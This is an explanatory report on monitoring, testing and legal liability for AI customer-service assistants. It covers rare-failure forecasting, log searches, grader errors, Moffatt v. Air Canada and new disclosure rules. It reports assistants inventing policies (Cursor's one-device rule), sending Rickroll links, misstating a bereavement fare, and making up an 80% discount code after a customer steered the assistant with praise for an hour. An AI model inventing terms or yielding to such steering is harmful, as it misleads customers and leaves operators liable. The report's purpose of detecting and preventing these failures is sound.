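Much of the risk often comes from a few questions that are unusually likely to trigger a failure. Suppose one customer in 10,000 asks for video tutorials that don't exist, and the assistant answers 1% of these requests with a Rickroll. The overall rate is one in a million, but a tester who asks for the tutorials 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing the Rickroll at least once. Thinking of the question is the hard part. When a host of the Latent Space podcast asked Flo Crivello how anyone could think of a test for Rickrolling, he agreed that it was tough.

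Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if a single answer would look fine, then extend the trend among the ten riskiest questions to a larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, not customer service. The forecasts can also depend heavily on which questions are in the test, and the method can't predict a kind of failure that nobody has thought to define.

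### Searching the logs for a known failure

Once an operator knows what a failure looks like, it can find other cases quickly. An employee would need more than 8,000 hours to read three million replies at ten seconds each. A program can search the same replies for a video address with a single database query, which is how Lindy found its earlier Rickrolls. If the operator has kept all its traces, it can also calculate how often the failure occurs.

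Failures without a fixed form are harder to find. To identify other customers who received Cursor's invented one-device rule, staff would have to search for phrases such as "one device", "single machine" and "per subscription", and then read the matches. They would still miss any wording they hadn't thought of, so their count of affected customers would be a minimum.

### Reading a sample and setting alerts

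An operator needs an example of a failure before it can search the logs for similar ones, and the most direct way to find one is to read conversations. If a failure affects one conversation in 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The operator can also read conversations that are more likely to contain failures, such as those with a complaint, a blocked link or a customer who asked the same thing twice. It should leave these added conversations out when estimating a failure rate, because they would make the rate look too high.

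Reviewers need to read whole conversations because some faults don't show in any single reply, such as asking for information the customer has already given or contradicting an earlier promise (Luo and Gao, 2026, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*). Luo and Gao also advise against relying on customer ratings, which can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users.

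Reading conversations carefully is slow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), reviewers took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case, or 10 to 15 cases a day. At that pace, one person would need 20 to 30 working days to review 300 conversations. These reviewers compared spoken and typed versions of each conversation with an ideal one, so a reviewer looking only for serious errors would be much faster.

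Alerts can cover every conversation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring, with alerts when the usual figures change significantly. In customer service, these figures could include the share of conversations handed to employees or the number of refunds per hour. Such alerts can detect a faulty update within hours, but a one-in-a-million failure doesn't visibly change an average.

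To catch rare but serious failures, the program should raise an alert after a single event that should never happen, such as a password reset link going to an address that isn't on the account. Meta took about six weeks to discover its account takeovers, and this alert could have fired on the first one. The alert should run separately from the tool gate, or one bug could disable both.

An operator without good monitoring may learn of a failure from the public. Chipotle's assistant made news through a LinkedIn post by the head of another software company, according to CX Foundation.

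### Stopping the assistant and correcting customers

An operator should be able to switch off one function and leave the rest of the assistant running. If the refund tool is faulty, the operator can disable it while the assistant continues to answer questions about opening hours. If the model is inventing policies, the operator may have to stop all its replies, as Who Gives A Crap did. Employees then have to handle the extra conversations, so the operator needs a staffing plan for a full shutdown.

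Human approval is a milder measure. Crivello described a setting that makes Lindy's software ask for confirmation before any chosen step. For example, the user can approve, reject or edit an email before it goes out. Lindy was also working on a way to store these edits and show the model similar ones in later tasks.

Approval suits email better than chat, where the customer is waiting. At 30 seconds per message, approving 1,000 messages would take more than eight hours. Reviewers might also have missed the Rickroll, because its address looks like any other YouTube link. Lindy's staff recognised the problem only when they clicked the link.

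The operator should tell affected customers about the error before the repair is finished, since some may be about to act on the wrong information. The operator can use traces to identify who received it. An employee should write the correction, or ordinary code should send a fixed text, because the faulty assistant could repeat its mistake.

### The survey behind the 74% figure

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that deployed AI agents for customer communications have shut them down or rolled them back, a figure that has been widely repeated. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the company, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses, commissioned and sponsored the survey, and an outside panel recruited the 2,527 respondents. All were senior staff at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and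 they reported on their own organisations.

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) shows that the survey asked whether an organisation had ever shut down a live AI agent, or gone back to an earlier version, because of a "governance failure". The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or brand risk | 20.8% |
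| Yes, because it could not be audited properly | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

*Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026), a story that Sinch produced and Stacker distributed, has an incorrect headline. The survey counted companies rather than chatbots, so a company that once returned one agent to an earlier version for an afternoon would count toward the 74%. Only about a fifth of respondents gave invented answers or risk to the brand as the reason, the one closest to most of the failures in the earlier sections.

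It is also unclear which respondents the 74% is based on. The survey included companies that were only planning to use AI agents, and 62% had one in production. If the 74% is a share of only the companies with an agent in production, it is about 46% of all respondents. Sinch's summary also gives slightly different shares for each answer.

Among companies that called their guardrails fully mature, 81% reported a rollback or shutdown. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals more failures. That is plausible, but the survey asked whether a rollback or shutdown had ever happened, and these companies may also have run more agents for longer, giving them more opportunities to have had one.

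Sinch's survey found a correlation of 0.52 between companies' satisfaction with their communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, and their confidence in deploying AI. Sinch concludes that this satisfaction is the best predictor of success, but it also reports that confident companies did not have fewer rollbacks. The survey does show that rollbacks are common at large companies, but the 74% figure is not a reliable measure of how common, and it does not measure how often assistants give wrong answers.

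### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

After stopping a failure, engineers have to decide what to repair. The July 2026 paper *Evidence-in-the-Loop* shows how traces can help. Its assistant answers questions for a financial platform. A program searches the help articles by keyword and by meaning, and a ranking model puts the 50 best candidates in order. Other code adds any business rules that apply. A language model then picks an article, asks the customer a question or hands the conversation over. The trace records each stage, so reviewers can see where the right answer was lost:

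| What the trace shows | What the engineers change |
|---|---|
| The search did not find the right article | The search query, or the help pages if no such article exists |
| The search found it, but the ranking model put it too low | The ranking model, using this case as a training example |
| The article was available, but the language model chose another | The model's instructions or training |
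| A business rule was wrong or applied in the wrong case | The rule |
| The assistant asked an unnecessary question or failed to ask a necessary one | The instructions on when to ask, or how the program handles context |

The engineers applied this method to 309 past questions for which they knew the right article. The search included that article among its 50 candidates in 97% of cases, but the ranking model put it first in only 56%. The language model, which read the top 20, chose the right article in 81%. Replacing that model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point. The engineers concluded that a larger model would not help much and that they should improve the ranking first. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how a current leading model would perform.

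They then tested the repairs on 200 conversations that they had kept out of training. A conversation passed only if every turn was right:

| Version | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Original | 173 (86.5%) |
| Retrained ranking model | 177 (88.5%) |
| Retrained language model | 181 (90.5%) |
| Both | 185 (92.5%) |

Retraining the ranking model produced only four more successful conversations, which could be chance, and the paper does not claim statistical significance. Retraining the language model helped more, although the diagnosis had suggested that the ranking was at fault. The engineers retrained the language model on just 117 pairs of better and worse decisions from earlier failures. The result suggests that teaching a model when to answer and when to ask can help even if replacing the model does not.

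After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations from each system and judged 89.5% of the new assistant's correct, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. The difference is too large to be chance, but customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have had different problems. The tests also don't cover the whole method, because the engineers had not yet fully labelled failures involving rules, clarifying questions and handoffs.

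Other operators could easily copy how the process collects labelled failures during ordinary support work. When an employee takes over a conversation, the screen shows the articles the assistant considered, and the employee marks the right one. Before any correction reaches the live assistant, the engineers check it by rerunning stored conversations.

### Automated graders and their errors

People can read only a small share of conversations, so many operators have a language model grade the rest against written criteria. These graders make mistakes too, which operators may not notice for a long time.

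Luo and Gao of Meta audited graders for assistants that answer customers on behalf of other businesses. They scored each grader by taking the share of faulty conversations it flagged and subtracting the share of good conversations it flagged. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that flags at random scores 0.

| | Faults of the assistant | Information the business never supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Graders, first audit | −0.02 | 0.30 |
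| Graders, last reported audit | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human reviewers, last reported audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The graders had been in use for more than a year before the first audit, which showed that they detected the assistant's own faults no better than chance. Checks on individual parts of the system had looked acceptable. The later improvement coincided with new guidelines, new graders and better reviewer training, so it is unclear which helped most. In a longer record for one assistant, the improvement stopped after four and a half months.

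People and an automated grader judged conversations more accurately together than either did alone. In the combined process, a person and the grader judge each conversation separately, and another reviewer settles any disagreement. For judging whether one assistant had completed the customer's task, accuracy was 76% for the grader, 68% for people and 82% for the combination. For another assistant, it was 75%, 75% and 82%. Part of the gain may come from the extra reviewer.

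Accuracy also depends on what the grader has to judge:

- Singh and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 retail and telecoms conversations. Average scores were fairly close for how efficiently the assistant used its turns. For the safety of actions that can't be undone, people's scores in the telecoms conversations were four to six times the graders'. The two graders mostly agreed with each other, so a second grader would not have revealed the problem.
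- At the Brazilian bank Nubank, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, tuned four graders with labelled examples and reached accuracies of 73% to 89%. Before tuning, one of them was right 69% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time. That grader's test set had only about 27 examples.
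- *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its grader a written note on what counted as success for each part of a task. Agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1. The figures are somewhat generous because cases that people found ambiguous counted as agreement.

Graders seem better suited to answering specific questions with known answers than to making general judgements about safety or quality. Operators should keep people involved in reviewing refunds, cancellations and account changes.

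Even a fairly good grader can distort the overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct replies but also 30% of wrong ones. If 95% of an assistant's replies are correct, the grader will accept 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87% of them. This grader understates the accuracy of any assistant that is right more than 75% of the time and overstates it for any that is right less often. It also makes improvements look smaller, so a rise from 90% to 95% appears as a rise from 84% to 87%.

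An operator that knows both acceptance rates can reverse the distortion:

true share correct = (share accepted − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = (0.87 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.95

The divisor is the same measure that Luo and Gao used. If it is close to zero, as in their first audit, the score cannot be corrected. To estimate the acceptance rates, people have to label a sample of replies that the grader has also judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled replies were enough for a 95% confidence interval ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to tell 90% from 95%. An operator comparing two versions of its assistant should also check the grader on each, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small remaining bias can make the worse version look better when the two are nearly equal.

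### Turning each failure into a permanent test

Lindy's staff can turn any stored conversation into a test with one click. They use good conversations as examples of how the assistant should respond, and edit bad ones to show what it should have done. The tests keep the customer's actual wording, which an engineer might not have thought of. Crivello advised other companies to buy such a tool, because the one Lindy built broke all the time.

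A test for a rare failure has to run many times. If the assistant Rickrolls 1% of customers who ask for tutorials, a single run will pass 99% of the time even without a repair. About 300 runs without a Rickroll would be reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen below 1%. A check in ordinary code needs only one run, in which the engineer feeds the original bad reply to the link checker and confirms that the checker blocks it. The test should reject any link that the operator didn't supply, not only the one to the Astley video.

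*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that operators keep a fixed set of tests that includes past failures. They should rerun it after any change to the model, the prompt or the ranking of search results, and after major updates to the documents. Gupta and colleagues argue that a change to one step of a procedure doesn't require new tests of the whole prompt. Skipping those tests saves time while engineers try out ideas, but the full set should still run before release because prompt changes can have side effects.

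Changing the model can break instructions that used to work. When Nubank moved its card-delivery assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model did not look up customer data before replying unless told to, whereas GPT-4.1 had done so without being told. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better than the old one on all of the bank's tests except conciseness.

The operator doesn't always know that the model has changed, because providers update hosted models without changing the version name (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*). If the provider offers a fixed version, the operator can use that and choose when to switch to a newer one. Otherwise, the operator can run a small set of tests every day and the full set when a result changes.

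Nubank first releases new versions to between 1% and 5% of customers. If an assistant writes two million replies a week, a version with 1% of the traffic writes 20,000. By the 3/p rule, a failure that occurs once in about 6,700 replies has a 95% chance of appearing within a week. The trial would have to last almost three years to have the same chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure, so the operator still has to watch for rare failures after the full release.

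## Who is answerable for what the assistant says

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes tell a customer something false, and the customer may lose money by acting on it. In the best-known dispute of this kind, a Canadian tribunal ordered the operator to compensate the customer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, as quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

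Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that explained this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. A link checker would have passed the reply because the link was genuine. A grounding check that compared the reply with the linked page would probably have stopped it.

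The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. Moffatt had to prove five things:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | It contradicted the airline's own bereavement page |
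| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another |
| Moffatt lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full fare |

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is the tribunal's, though press accounts often attribute the argument to the airline. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website and Air Canada responsible for everything on the website.

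The airline also pointed to its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defence without deciding whether such terms could have worked.

Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the bereavement fare. The tribunal made two C$10 calculation errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. It put the cost of the tickets at C$1,630.36 rather than C$1,640.36, and the discounted outbound ticket at C$474.23 rather than C$464.23. With both errors corrected, its figures give damages of C$670.88.

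### How far the decision reaches

The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an Air Canada employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case from written submissions. Hedley (2024), in a message to a private law mailing list (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Courts may still find the reasoning persuasive, because it applies an ordinary rule about careless statements. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* expect courts, at least initially, to place the risk on the companies that use AI, particularly when the other party is a consumer.

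The case is also weaker evidence about language models than many summaries suggest. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. An employee may have written the wrong answer in advance, as happened with Olive's birthday lines, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an example of a chatbot inventing a policy. The tribunal didn't need to know how the answer was produced, since it held the airline responsible either way.

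Whether a script or a model produced the answer could matter more in a later case. An operator can read a scripted reply before publishing it, but nobody at the company reads a model's reply before the customer does. A court might therefore ask what checks a careful operator would have used. Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools.

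### Apparent authority

If an assistant offers a customer a discount, the customer may want the goods at that price, not just compensation for a false statement. The customer could argue for this under apparent authority, a rule that lets an agent bind a business if the business has led others to believe the agent may act for it.

Suppose a furniture shop privately tells a salesperson never to give more than 10% off, and the salesperson sells a sofa at 15% off. The salesperson had no actual authority to give that discount, but the shop will generally have to honour the price because it put the salesperson on the shop floor and the customer could not have known about the limit.

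Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that the same rule should cover customer-service chatbots. The operator puts its brand on the chat window, gives the assistant an official role and chooses the safeguards. The customer can't see the system prompt and can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one.

This part of the rule suits software well because it depends on what the business showed the customer, so a court would not have to decide whether a model understands or intends anything. Other parts fit less well, since agents are normally people or companies and a chatbot is neither. Hinojosa replies that courts can apply the rule without treating AI as a legal person, and cites the Moffatt decision in support. But the Canadian tribunal in Moffatt did not rely on apparent authority. It treated the chatbot's words as the company's own, which courts can also do to avoid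 the question.

The rule should also depend on the kind of promise. Customers expect a support assistant to explain the returns policy, so they can reasonably believe what it tells them about returns, but few would expect it to negotiate the price of a large order. The rule is of little use to a customer who was given an invented restriction, such as the one-device limit from Cursor's "Sam", because there is no promise to enforce. That customer would have to show a loss from relying on the false statement.

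### An 80% discount that nobody approved

In February 2026, someone claiming to own a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. The post is unverified and gives only the owner's side. According to the technology site KOCPC, the business used an AI assistant to answer basic questions outside working hours. A customer talked to it for about an hour, first testing its arithmetic and praising the results, then discussing hypothetical discounts. The assistant made up a discount code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000.

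Hinojosa adds that the ordering system did not accept the code. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the comments on the order. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid.

The amount at stake here would depend heavily on the legal basis of the claim. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, enforcing the promise would cost the business £6,400, because the customer would pay only £1,600. A misrepresentation claim would only compensate the customer for losses, and a customer who has got the deposit back may have none. In Moffatt's case, the two approaches would have given much the same result, because the tribunal used the bereavement fare to calculate the loss.

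The customer would probably struggle to enforce the discount. English courts generally don't let a buyer hold a seller to a price the buyer knew was a mistake. An 80% reduction on a large order is suspicious, although some clearance sales offer that much, and the customer had also seen the system reject the code. Spending an hour steering the assistant suggests bad faith, although asking for a discount is not dishonest. The customer's position would be much stronger if the assistant had offered 10% in answer to one ordinary question and the checkout had accepted the code.

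A disclaimer may not protect an operator. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let businesses rely on standard disclaimers while presenting a chatbot as an official service channel. The tribunal's reasoning is consistent with this, since it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. But the tribunal did not rule on a disclaimer, so its decision does not settle whether a contract term could have protected the airline against a consumer, a question Low (2024) raised on the same mailing list as Hedley.

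A specific notice is likely to help more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. If the operator states in the chat window that the assistant can't offer discounts and that the checkout shows the final price, it is less reasonable for a customer to believe an offer of 80% off. The same notice would not help with a wrong answer about the returns policy, which the operator invites customers to ask about.

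### Which rules are in force

Legislators and regulators have mostly concentrated on whether customers know they are talking to a machine and can reach a person. Only the New York proposal also deals directly with wrong answers:

| Place | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
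| California | Disclose the chatbot and give customers a way to reach a person | Signed on 28 September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City | Disclose automation, offer a route to a person and avoid unhelpful or wrong answers | Proposed on 20 October 2026; no start date |

The EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that most of Article 50 applied on schedule. The duty falls on the provider of the AI system. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that this includes organisations that have developed a chatbot under their own brand, so an operator can't assume that the duty falls only on the model's developer. An assistant that signs its emails with a human first name would need a clear label.

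California's law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*, they must let customers request a human agent through their website during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $5,000 per violation. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) instead gives $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

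The New York proposal would reach further because it covers companies of any size that do business in the city, and it applies to old telephone menus as well as AI. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The city calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California's governor had signed a law on the same subject three weeks earlier. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, two days before the city's scheduled hearing, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

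*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the city would presume a violation if a company offered no route to a person, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The company could meet the requirement with a callback or a contact form when no employee is free. To justify the rule, the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

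The draft also states that using a technology is no defence to a violation of any rule the agency enforces. City agencies had taken the same position in September, in a joint statement that announced no new legal standard. The city already prohibits deceptive trade practices, so a company can face a complaint about a chatbot's false statement even if the new rule never takes effect.

### What operators need to change

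In the Moffatt case, the customer had a screenshot of the conversation and the airline offered almost no evidence. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for the bereavement fare partly because Air Canada, which knew its own fares, gave no other. An operator that keeps its traces can show what its assistant wrote, what text it had retrieved and whether the customer spent a long time steering it. The operator should also keep dated copies of its policies and of any notice in the chat window, because traces don't record what else was on the screen. If these records show that the customer is right, the operator can settle early. Air Canada probably spent more on arguing over C$650.88 for more than a year than it would have spent on the refund.

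WilmerHale advises companies to decide which records to preserve before the New York agency contacts them, because the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The proposed rule would also require companies to count, at least once a year, the conversations resolved without a transfer to a person and the conversations with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count helps check the first, because a customer who comes back the next day may not have had the problem solved, but neither count includes customers who gave up for good.

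For prices, refunds and deadlines, the safest reply uses wording that an employee has approved and that ordinary code inserts. The website and the assistant should take this wording from the same record, so that they can't contradict each other as Air Canada's did. Discount codes should come only from a tool that limits the size of the discount. In the British case, the ordering system rejected the invented code, but the business still accepted a deposit on an order with the code in its comments. A check before the business took the deposit would have stopped the order.

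A customer will usually claim against the operator, which may then try to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the assistant. Pinsent Masons' lawyers say this is possible in some circumstances, but that liability becomes more complicated when one company develops a tool and another uses it. The contract should therefore assign responsibility for each likely cause of error. A vendor might accept responsibility for a guardrail it configured wrongly, but not for an outdated price in the operator's documents. The operator also needs a right to the traces, because it may be unable to prove the cause without them. It needs a right to notice before the vendor changes the model, too.

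A cap on the vendor's liability can leave most of the loss with the operator. Suppose the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $50,000, and the assistant gives 1,000 customers a wrong answer that costs the operator $650 each. The operator can recover at most $50,000 of the $650,000 loss from the vendor. Insurance may not cover the rest. PYMNTS reports that insurers, like courts and regulators, are leaving businesses to pay for invented answers, so an operator should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers false statements by an AI assistant.

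A vendor's pricing also affects how the assistant treats customers. If the vendor charges the same fee when an employee has to finish the conversation, the operator pays for both the software and the employee's time. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That makes it cheaper for the operator to let the assistant hand over a disputed refund instead of improvising an answer.
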